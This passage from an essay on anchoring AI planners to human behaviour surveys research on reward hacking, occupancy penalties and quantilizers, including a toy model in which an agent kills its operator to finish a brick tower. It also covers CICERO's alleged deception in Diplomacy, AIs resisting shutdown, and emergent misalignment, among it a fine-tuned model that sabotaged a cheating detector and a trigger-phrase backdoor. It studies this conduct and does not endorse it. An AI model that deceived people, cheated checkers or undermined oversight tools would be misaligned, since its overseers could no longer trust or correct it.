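| SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing 13 tokens per answer raised the original model's accuracy on problems from the 2025 competition from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own score.

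Most of the tokens swapped in from the original model looked reasonable, and a human reader might have considered them interchangeable with the ones they replaced, but they still disrupted the reasoning. Two policies can therefore be close at nearly every step, and look alike to a reader at the remaining steps, yet produce quite different results.

Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the researchers allowed more token swaps. The first few swaps had a measurable effect, but the experiment doesn't show that a single token decides everything. The tasks were also mathematics problems, where nothing a model writes can do damage.

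The results show that limiting a planner to a list of candidate tokens would restrain it very little. Where the models disagreed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the original model's three most likely tokens more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. A list of three tokens per step would therefore have allowed most of these changes. This is partly reassuring, because training mostly selected tokens the original model might have written anyway. But it also means that a planner can end up far from the original model's behavior through choices that each look ordinary.

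The size of the divergence at a token is a poor guide to that token's importance. *FIPO* (2026), a later paper by the same team, cites earlier research that found KL divergence and similar measures failed to locate the critical changes. The team instead weighted each token during training by how much the model's probabilities for the *following* tokens had shifted. With this weighting, accuracy on the 2024 competition settled at about 56%, compared with 50% for DAPO. The gain fits the idea that a token matters mostly because of its effect on later tokens, though the team was trying to improve the model's reasoning, not to restrain it.

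### Similar actions, different states

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied the same problem for planners in general. They start from how designers choose a proxy reward. In a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because higher speeds usually accompany shorter commutes when people drive normally. But a planner that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

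They call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, which serves as the anchor. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns. An *r*-correlated proxy can therefore be good for ordinary behavior but badly wrong in situations that ordinary behavior never reaches.

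The usual penalty compares action distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state, or each combination of state and action. The two comparisons can give very different results. Their version of the usual penalty averages the divergence over time, giving later steps less weight. Suppose the first of many steps has a weight of 0.001. At that step, the base policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that leads permanently to a part of the world it can't otherwise reach. A planner that always takes this action and then copies the base policy has an average action divergence of only 0.0046 nats. But it spends all its time where the base policy spends 1% of its time, so the divergence between their occupancy measures is 4.6 nats, a thousand times as large.

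Small deviations from a base policy can also add up. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, one planner usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy, because saving money on insulin came first in its proxy reward. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

A KL budget for the whole episode is less vulnerable to this than an average per step. It would count all 4.6 nats in the first example, and the KL divergence between the states two policies reach cannot exceed the total divergence of their actions. But 4.6 nats would be well within the budgets Cohen and colleagues tried, and their planner kept up its odd behavior in longer conversations with the same total budget.

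### A penalty on the states a planner reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee a minimum change in true reward. A penalty on occupancy can:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is one less than the average ratio of the planner's occupancy to the base policy's over the states and actions the planner visits. If *r* is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations, then the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.4. If *r* is 0.3, the lower bound is about −0.2, so the true reward may have fallen. A designer can therefore use a weaker penalty when the proxy is better.

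Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of the planner's probability of an outcome to the base policy's, while KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared grows much faster when the planner makes rare outcomes more likely. Suppose the base policy reaches some outcome once in a million times and a planner reaches it 1% of the time, but otherwise behaves the same. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100. A chi-squared penalty is better suited to preventing rare disasters, which a KL penalty may barely discourage.

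An open-world designer may not be able to meet the theorem's conditions. The planner must visit only combinations of state and action that the base policy also visits. The proxy reward needs a finite standard deviation, which rules out the most heavy-tailed rewards, including the one in the earlier example. Somebody also has to estimate *r*, which people could do by judging a sample of ordinary behavior. That is easier than judging everything a planner might try. Even then, Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some problems no policy can raise the guaranteed gain above zero, although better policies exist.

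They tested the idea in five settings: traffic, glucose, a simulated pandemic, a chatbot, and a robot that waters tomatoes. In the pandemic, the proxy reward left out the political downsides of some decisions. The chatbot was trained on a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward. The robot could also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. Because occupancy is hard to compute directly, they trained a second network to distinguish the planner's states from the base policy's, and lowered the planner's reward in states that seemed unlike the base policy's.

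The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher rewards are better. The occupancy rows are based on combinations of state and action.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
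| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that came from optimizing the proxy alone, which is evidence for anchoring in general, including the ordinary KL penalty on actions. But in the pandemic and glucose settings, the penalties on actions left the planner no better than the base policy. The occupancy penalties recovered most of the possible improvement in glucose control and a small part of it in the pandemic setting.

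Like Gao and colleagues, they could find the best setting only by measuring the true reward. Occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters for designers who can't measure the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the same framework with robust optimization, a family of methods for finding the best result in the worst case.

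The chatbot column has no occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt and doesn't go on to act in the situation its reply creates. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ as developers train agents that hold long conversations and use tools. Occupancy is also hardest to measure for such agents. A few numbers can describe much of a patient's glucose control, but the state of an agent's world includes files, servers and what other people now believe. The second network can only detect unfamiliar states that appear in its data.

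### Quantilizing one step at a time

A quantilizer raises the expected harm of a single decision by at most a factor of 1/*q*. If it makes several decisions in a row, the factors multiply. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each step can become up to 1/*q* times as likely. After *n* steps the worst-case factor is

(1/*q*)ⁿ

Suppose people take each of six steps one time in ten, so they follow the whole path one time in a million. If each step ranks highest when its turn comes, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes all six every time, which makes the path a million times more likely. A planner that ranks steps by where they lead would produce this result if the path ended in a very high score.

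To keep the total factor at 10, the designer would have to set *q* at 0.68 for six steps and 0.977 for a hundred. For 10,000 steps, *q* would have to be 0.99977, so the planner would discard only the worst 0.023% of options at each step and do little more than imitate humans.

The worst case arises only when harm depends on a combination of steps. If each step can do harm only by itself, as with a series of unrelated purchases, quantilizing multiplies the expected harm of each step, and therefore the total, by at most ten. That limit on the total doesn't apply to steps that together build a piece of malicious software. MIRI mentions another way to limit consequences, which Taylor called targeted-impact quantilization. The designer specifies a restricted domain in which the agent should have little impact, without requiring that its overall impact be low. The designer must therefore know in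 advance which part of the world needs protection.

### Quantilizing whole plans

The obvious fix is to rank complete plans and choose one from the top fraction *q*, which makes the factor 1/*q* however long the plan is. But the agent has to predict how the world will respond to each plan before it acts, since it can't try them all. A game program can play out thousands of continuations in an exact simulator, but no such simulator exists for a company or the internet. At *q* = 0.000001, the agent would have to generate and score about a million complete plans to find one it can use.

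The anchor also has to be accurate about entire plans. If an imitation network assigns a harmful step twice its true probability at each of 20 points in a plan, it overestimates the probability of the whole plan by a factor of about a million.

Contributors to AI alignment forums have debated whether a designer could make the step-by-step version safe instead. The worry is that a planner much better than people at judging consequences would still reach the outcome it prefers by choosing, from the steps people find acceptable, the ones that lead there. The reply is that the agent could rank short stretches of action by how good the user judges the situation to be at the end of each one, rather than by a distant goal, so that no step ranks higher for preparing a later one. Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive to prepare later steps by training each step only on its own reward.

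A chess program of this kind would keep reaching positions that its user considers good but could have reached only with luck. It should play much better than the user, though not as well as an unrestricted program. The critic was still concerned about how much this depends on the user's judgment. In chess, people misjudge many of the strongest moves, and an agent that selects for high ratings could end up selecting actions that people overrate.

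Whole-plan quantilizing can also become dangerous as plans get longer. *The murderous shortcut*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with an agent that has to build a tower by placing a certain number of bricks in a row. At each step, the anchor places a normal brick a quarter of the time and a wobbly brick a quarter of the time. With a probability of 10⁻²⁰, it kills its human operator and places a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing. In the model, the agent samples from the anchor's plans but keeps only those that finish the tower, much as a quantilizer would.

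If both kinds of brick are acceptable, killing the operator gives no advantage, and it stays very unlikely until the tower has around 10²⁰ bricks. In the other version, the clumsy operator knocks over any tower that contains a wobbly brick. While the operator lives, only a normal brick will do, so each step succeeds a quarter of the time. Afterward either brick works and each step succeeds half the time. Killing the operator early therefore doubles the chance of success at every remaining step. The post's formula gives these results:

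| Bricks in the tower | Chance that a successful plan includes killing the operator |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% |
| 60 | 4% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 70 | 98% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

The quantilizer's guarantee still holds here, but it no longer limits anything. Only about one plan in 10⁴² completes a 75-brick tower, so *q* is about 10⁻⁴² and the guarantee allows harm to become 10⁴² times as likely. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, the anchor would have to give the killing a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ per step, and we couldn't expect any training method to get a probability that small right.

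The post presents this as a toy model that leaves out oversight and how real systems choose plans. Its result depends on an action that makes many later actions more useful. The post's example is an agent copying itself onto 1,000 servers. Diplomacy has a mild version of this, since a player who captures supply centers can build more units and then has more orders to choose from. But the board has only 34 centers, and new units can only be given the same kinds of orders as the old ones.

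## Whether humanlike behavior implies benign aims

The limits on rare actions take no account of what a planner wants. Part of the appeal of a human anchor, though, is the hope that a system that behaves like a person will also want what people want, and that such a system would be fairly safe. This hope combines three separate claims:

- The system acts as people do.
- It has motives like theirs.
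- Those motives are safe in a system with superhuman power.

A system can act as people do without having their motives. The chess network Maia predicts about half of the moves made by the human players it imitates, but its training only rewards matching them, so it learns their blunders along with their winning moves. Two bookkeepers can keep identical records for years, one because she is honest and the other because no sum has yet been worth stealing. A model trained on those records fits them equally well with either motive. The bookkeepers act differently only when the sum is large enough, which is rare in the data. A system that acted like an honest person in every situation would be safe whatever its motives, but no test covers every situation.

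Humanlike motives don't guarantee safety in a very powerful system either. People with ordinary motives get along partly because none of them can overpower everyone else. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, even though they aren't trying to wipe out humanity. An AI with the same attitudes would resist shutdown and retraining, and one with superhuman power might succeed.

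Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, argues that safety doesn't require humanlike motives. He wants systems that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power. Strange motives could be enough, as long as they produce this behavior on the dangerous inputs the system actually meets. He compares such systems to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they misclassify some pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

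### How CICERO tied its messages to its moves

CICERO, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy with negotiation, passed for a human player, and people still disagree about whether it deceived its opponents. Players negotiate in private before each turn, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes an anchor, a network trained on human games, that predicts each player's orders from the board and the players' messages to each other. If England agrees to withdraw a fleet, the anchor assigns the withdrawal a higher probability.

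Imitation alone would make CICERO easy to exploit. Meta (2022) gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the training data, such messages appear only after a real agreement, so an imitator might leave Paris even if doing so was a blunder. CICERO therefore used piKL to weigh the anchor's predictions against the value of each order.

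For its own orders, CICERO took the action with the highest value of

expected score + λ · ln τ(a)

with λ = 0.003. It used a stronger anchor when predicting the other players. Unlike the policy that solves the anchored objective, CICERO always took the top action instead of sampling.

Suppose that people in CICERO's position keep a certain promise 90% of the time and break it 10%. If both choices are equally valuable, CICERO always keeps the promise, while a planner that samples breaks it 10% of the time, as people do. If breaking the promise is worth more than keeping it by over 0.003 · ln 9, or about 0.7 percentage points of score (the average score is 14.3%), CICERO always breaks it. A faithful model of human Diplomacy includes broken promises, and the anchor penalizes them only to the extent that they are unusual.

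The developers had to get honesty from other parts of the system. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain how they tied messages to plans:

1. They trained a model to infer a player's planned orders from the conversation. They left out the 5% of turns that showed the strongest signs of lying, which they judged by how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".
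2. They used this model to label every message in the human data with the orders it implied.
3. They trained the dialogue model to write each message from its label. A human lie was therefore usually paired with what the player claimed to be planning, and the model learned to write messages that matched the orders it was given.
4. During play, they gave the dialogue model the orders CICERO currently intended for itself, along with the orders it wanted from the other player.

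In a small test, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time. The developers also filtered CICERO's messages before sending them. One filter removed messages that made its intended orders look less likely, and caught 65% of the mismatches in a test. Another predicted how the recipient would respond to each of eight possible messages, and discarded the worst three if the choice made enough difference to CICERO's expected score. This second filter helped keep CICERO from revealing its attacks, so it could write only true messages and still leave out what its victim most needed to know.

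CICERO played 40 anonymous games against 82 people in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The players did not know they were facing an AI. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues call CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

### The dispute over its honesty

Park, Goldstein and colleagues read transcripts of the games and concluded in *AI Deception* (2023) that CICERO was an expert liar. In one game, playing as France, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. In another game, playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack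 first.

Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote that CICERO would never intentionally backstab an ally, although it sometimes changed its mind. CICERO recalculated its plans whenever it sent or received a message, and it reasoned about conversations only in terms of the current turn, so each message could have matched its plan when CICERO sent it. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because CICERO made its promise to England after planning the attack with Germany.

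The LessWrong post *We need to talk about Cicero* concedes that Cicero's plan could in theory have changed between each message and the next. It calls this an absurd way to think about deception, since a plan that lasts only a few seconds hardly counts as an intention.

The two sides partly disagree about what deception is. Park and colleagues define it as regularly producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs and goals. By this definition, the North Sea messages count as deception even if CICERO's plan changed several times. Lewis's defense concerns whether each message matched the plan behind it, which can't be determined from the messages alone. But even if he is right, an agent that is truthful about its current plan but can drop it a moment later is a poor ally. Only the anchor favored keeping an earlier promise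 for its own sake, and the anchor's weight was small.

Park and colleagues also report a plainer falsehood. After a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. It was probably imitating human players rather than deceiving strategically. Brown and colleagues say that the dialogue model tended to invent details of a personal life because players often chat about theirs, and that they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. A penalty for unlikely text can't catch this kind of falsehood, because a person could ordinarily write the same sentence and be telling the truth.

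*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured honesty in 24 new games between CICERO and people who knew a program was playing. The study used software to compare the moves players promised in their messages with the moves they made. It also asked people to mark every message they received and thought was a lie.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Marked as lies by recipients |
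|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 1.2% | – |

Per message, CICERO broke commitments about half as often as people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions are weak evidence, because they correctly identified only five lies in the messages they sent each other. The software that detected broken commitments wasn't very reliable either. Only about half of the commitments it flagged were broken, it missed 29% of the broken ones, and it couldn't detect a false offer of a general alliance.

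CICERO's advantage also depends on counting broken commitments per message, because it sent about twice as many messages per game as a human player. The software flagged about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each copy of CICERO and 1.4 for each person.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it didn't win by persuading people. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO knows what moves to make but "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

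Researchers also disagree on whether lying helps in Diplomacy. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) calls deception crucial to winning. But Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on CICERO, told Vice that the program played better when it didn't lie (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*). He added that the language model had to overcome the lying in its human training data. If he is right, CICERO became more honest by moving away from human behavior, and a stronger anchor to that data would have made it less honest.

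### The case for humanlike motives

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives an early argument for human anchors: an agent that imitates well-behaved people closely enough should behave well too. The paper adds several caveats, including that the agent must still imitate people well in new situations and that it can't easily outperform the people it copies.

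Training on human text also gives a model human concepts. Carlsmith contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes because people had no concept of a gene until recently. A language model has to understand honesty and harmlessness early in its training, since people write about them often. It can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but later training can more easily reinforce a concept the model already has. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured by how well fairly simple training has produced good behavior that generalizes to new situations.

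Humanlike motives would also make a model easier to predict. If a model's behavior comes from a mix of unfamiliar drives, its designers will have trouble predicting what it will do in situations they haven't tested. Carlsmith accepts that this unpredictability makes alien motives more dangerous. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human system with such motives to turn down power, even though it might work.

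*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues more generally that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too, and that if people can't, there is little hope anyway. But the argument holds only for AIs with good social motives, and according to the post, nobody yet knows how to write a program that produces them.

### Motives that are safe only in the weak

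People lie, take revenge and seek power, so an anchor trained on everyone's behavior includes these behaviors too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares CICERO with politicians, who can use deception to win or gain power.

Carlsmith gives a useful way to think about when such motives lead to disaster. Whether a system tries to seize power depends on four things:

- how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option;
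- how averse it is to the steps involved in seizing power;
- how much it fears failing;
- how much it wants the power.

An ordinary person may want power a little but be held back by the likelihood of failure and prison. If the same person could take over easily and safely, only scruples and satisfaction with what they have would hold them back. Records of human behavior mostly come from people who could have been stopped, so they show little about how much restraint would remain without that risk.

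Carlsmith would rather rely on something like a firm rule against certain actions, whatever their consequences. An anchor also penalizes actions directly rather than by their results, but it penalizes them for how unusual they are, whether or not they are wrong.

He also acknowledges that a system pursuing an ambitious goal will have an incentive to get around any rule of this kind. An agent forbidden to break the law will find it harder to make money, and it may look for the nearest strategy the rule doesn't cover. If the agent is anchored to human behavior, that could be a harmful strategy that people use fairly often.

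### Predicting a person is a different task

Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), argues that training a model to predict people doesn't make it think like one. One of his examples is a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. A person can choose a text, compute its hash, and write the hash first and the text second. To predict the text from the hash, a model would have to reverse the code, which is far harder than anything the person did. So perfect prediction can require abilities that the people who wrote the training text didn't have, and nothing in the training requires the model to reach its answers the way they did.

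Humanlike output therefore doesn't imply humanlike motives, but this doesn't mean the model's motives are bad. A model that only predicts may have no motives at all. An anchored planner uses only the model's probabilities, so the model's inner workings matter mainly in unfamiliar situations, where they determine what those probabilities are.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers whether a predictor can be used safely by asking it to predict what people would write. It warns that this becomes risky when the user wants something beyond human ability, because the most likely author of such a text may be an AI.

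Suppose, for example, that the anchor gives a text a 99.9% chance of having a human author and a 0.1% chance of an AI author. The planner's reward favors texts that meet a very high standard, met by one in a million human texts and one in ten AI texts. About 99% of the texts that meet the standard then come from the AI author. If the planner selects for them, its output is no longer close to what a person would write, even though the anchor initially gave human authors almost all the probability. If the model has learned from fiction that powerful AIs are treacherous, the text it predicts for the AI author could be treacherous too.

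### Narrow training that changes a model's character

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed that training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior across a wide range of unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

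On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers praised tyrants or said that AIs should enslave humans. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, and lower in an open model trained the same way.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the model's character seems to have changed because of what the examples implied about the assistant, not because of the code itself.

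Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. Without the phrase, it almost never gave misaligned answers, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found a well-behaved assistant. This is an example of the bookkeeper problem in a real model.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters.

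These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat the checkers (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned on unrelated tests. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting this cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared.

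This matters for anchored planners because the model apparently learned from a flawed checker that it was the kind of assistant that cheats. An anchor that only slightly reduced the cheating might leave that lesson in place. Changing the instructions removed most of that lesson without reducing the cheating.

### Moves within the human distribution

Research on the internals of these models suggests that they switch to characters they have already learned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for internal features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The feature that best controlled the misalignment responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the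 misalignment. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior undid most of the damage.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic's research program, describes directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery. When fine-tuning moved a model further along one of these directions, the model showed the trait more strongly.

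If this account is right, emergent misalignment mostly shifts a model within the distribution of human text, toward people and fictional characters it learned to predict during pretraining. The model still behaves very differently from the assistant its developers wanted.

Such a move may need very little divergence. Suppose the anchor's predictions are a mixture of many characters, and a villain has a weight of *w*. The anchor then gives every conversation at least *w* times the probability that the villain gives it, so a planner that plays the villain perfectly has a total divergence of at most

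ln(1/*w*)

If *w* is one in 1,000, the limit is 6.9 nats, no matter how long the conversation lasts. Cohen and colleagues' theorem describes the same kind of switch, but their planner needs a rule for seeking reward that might take thousands of bits to describe. A pretrained model has already learned to imitate villains from its training text, so switching to one can require far less divergence.

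Betley and colleagues did not report the KL divergence between their models before and after training, but the rates of misaligned answers they reported imply a minimum. If GPT-4o originally gave such answers once in 10,000 times, raising the rate to 20% requires a divergence of at least 1.3 nats per answer. If the original rate was one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 nats. The actual divergence could be much higher, since fine-tuning also changes style and length, but the change in character alone could fit easily within a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

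A KL penalty can still help if it covers the right situations. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty for diverging from the original model on subjects outside the harmful training data. With the penalty, a model trained on bad medical advice learned to give such advice, which the penalty didn't cover, without becoming misaligned in general. Without the penalty, training favored general misalignment, which fitted the data more efficiently and was more stable.

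The choice of anchor matters as much as the strength of the penalty. If training a model as an assistant reduces the villain's weight from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, the divergence needed to play the villain throughout could rise from 6.9 to 20.7 nats. This anchor protects better than a pure imitation of people because it is less representative of them. But GPT-4o had already gone through such training, and fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of bad code was enough to make it play the villain again.
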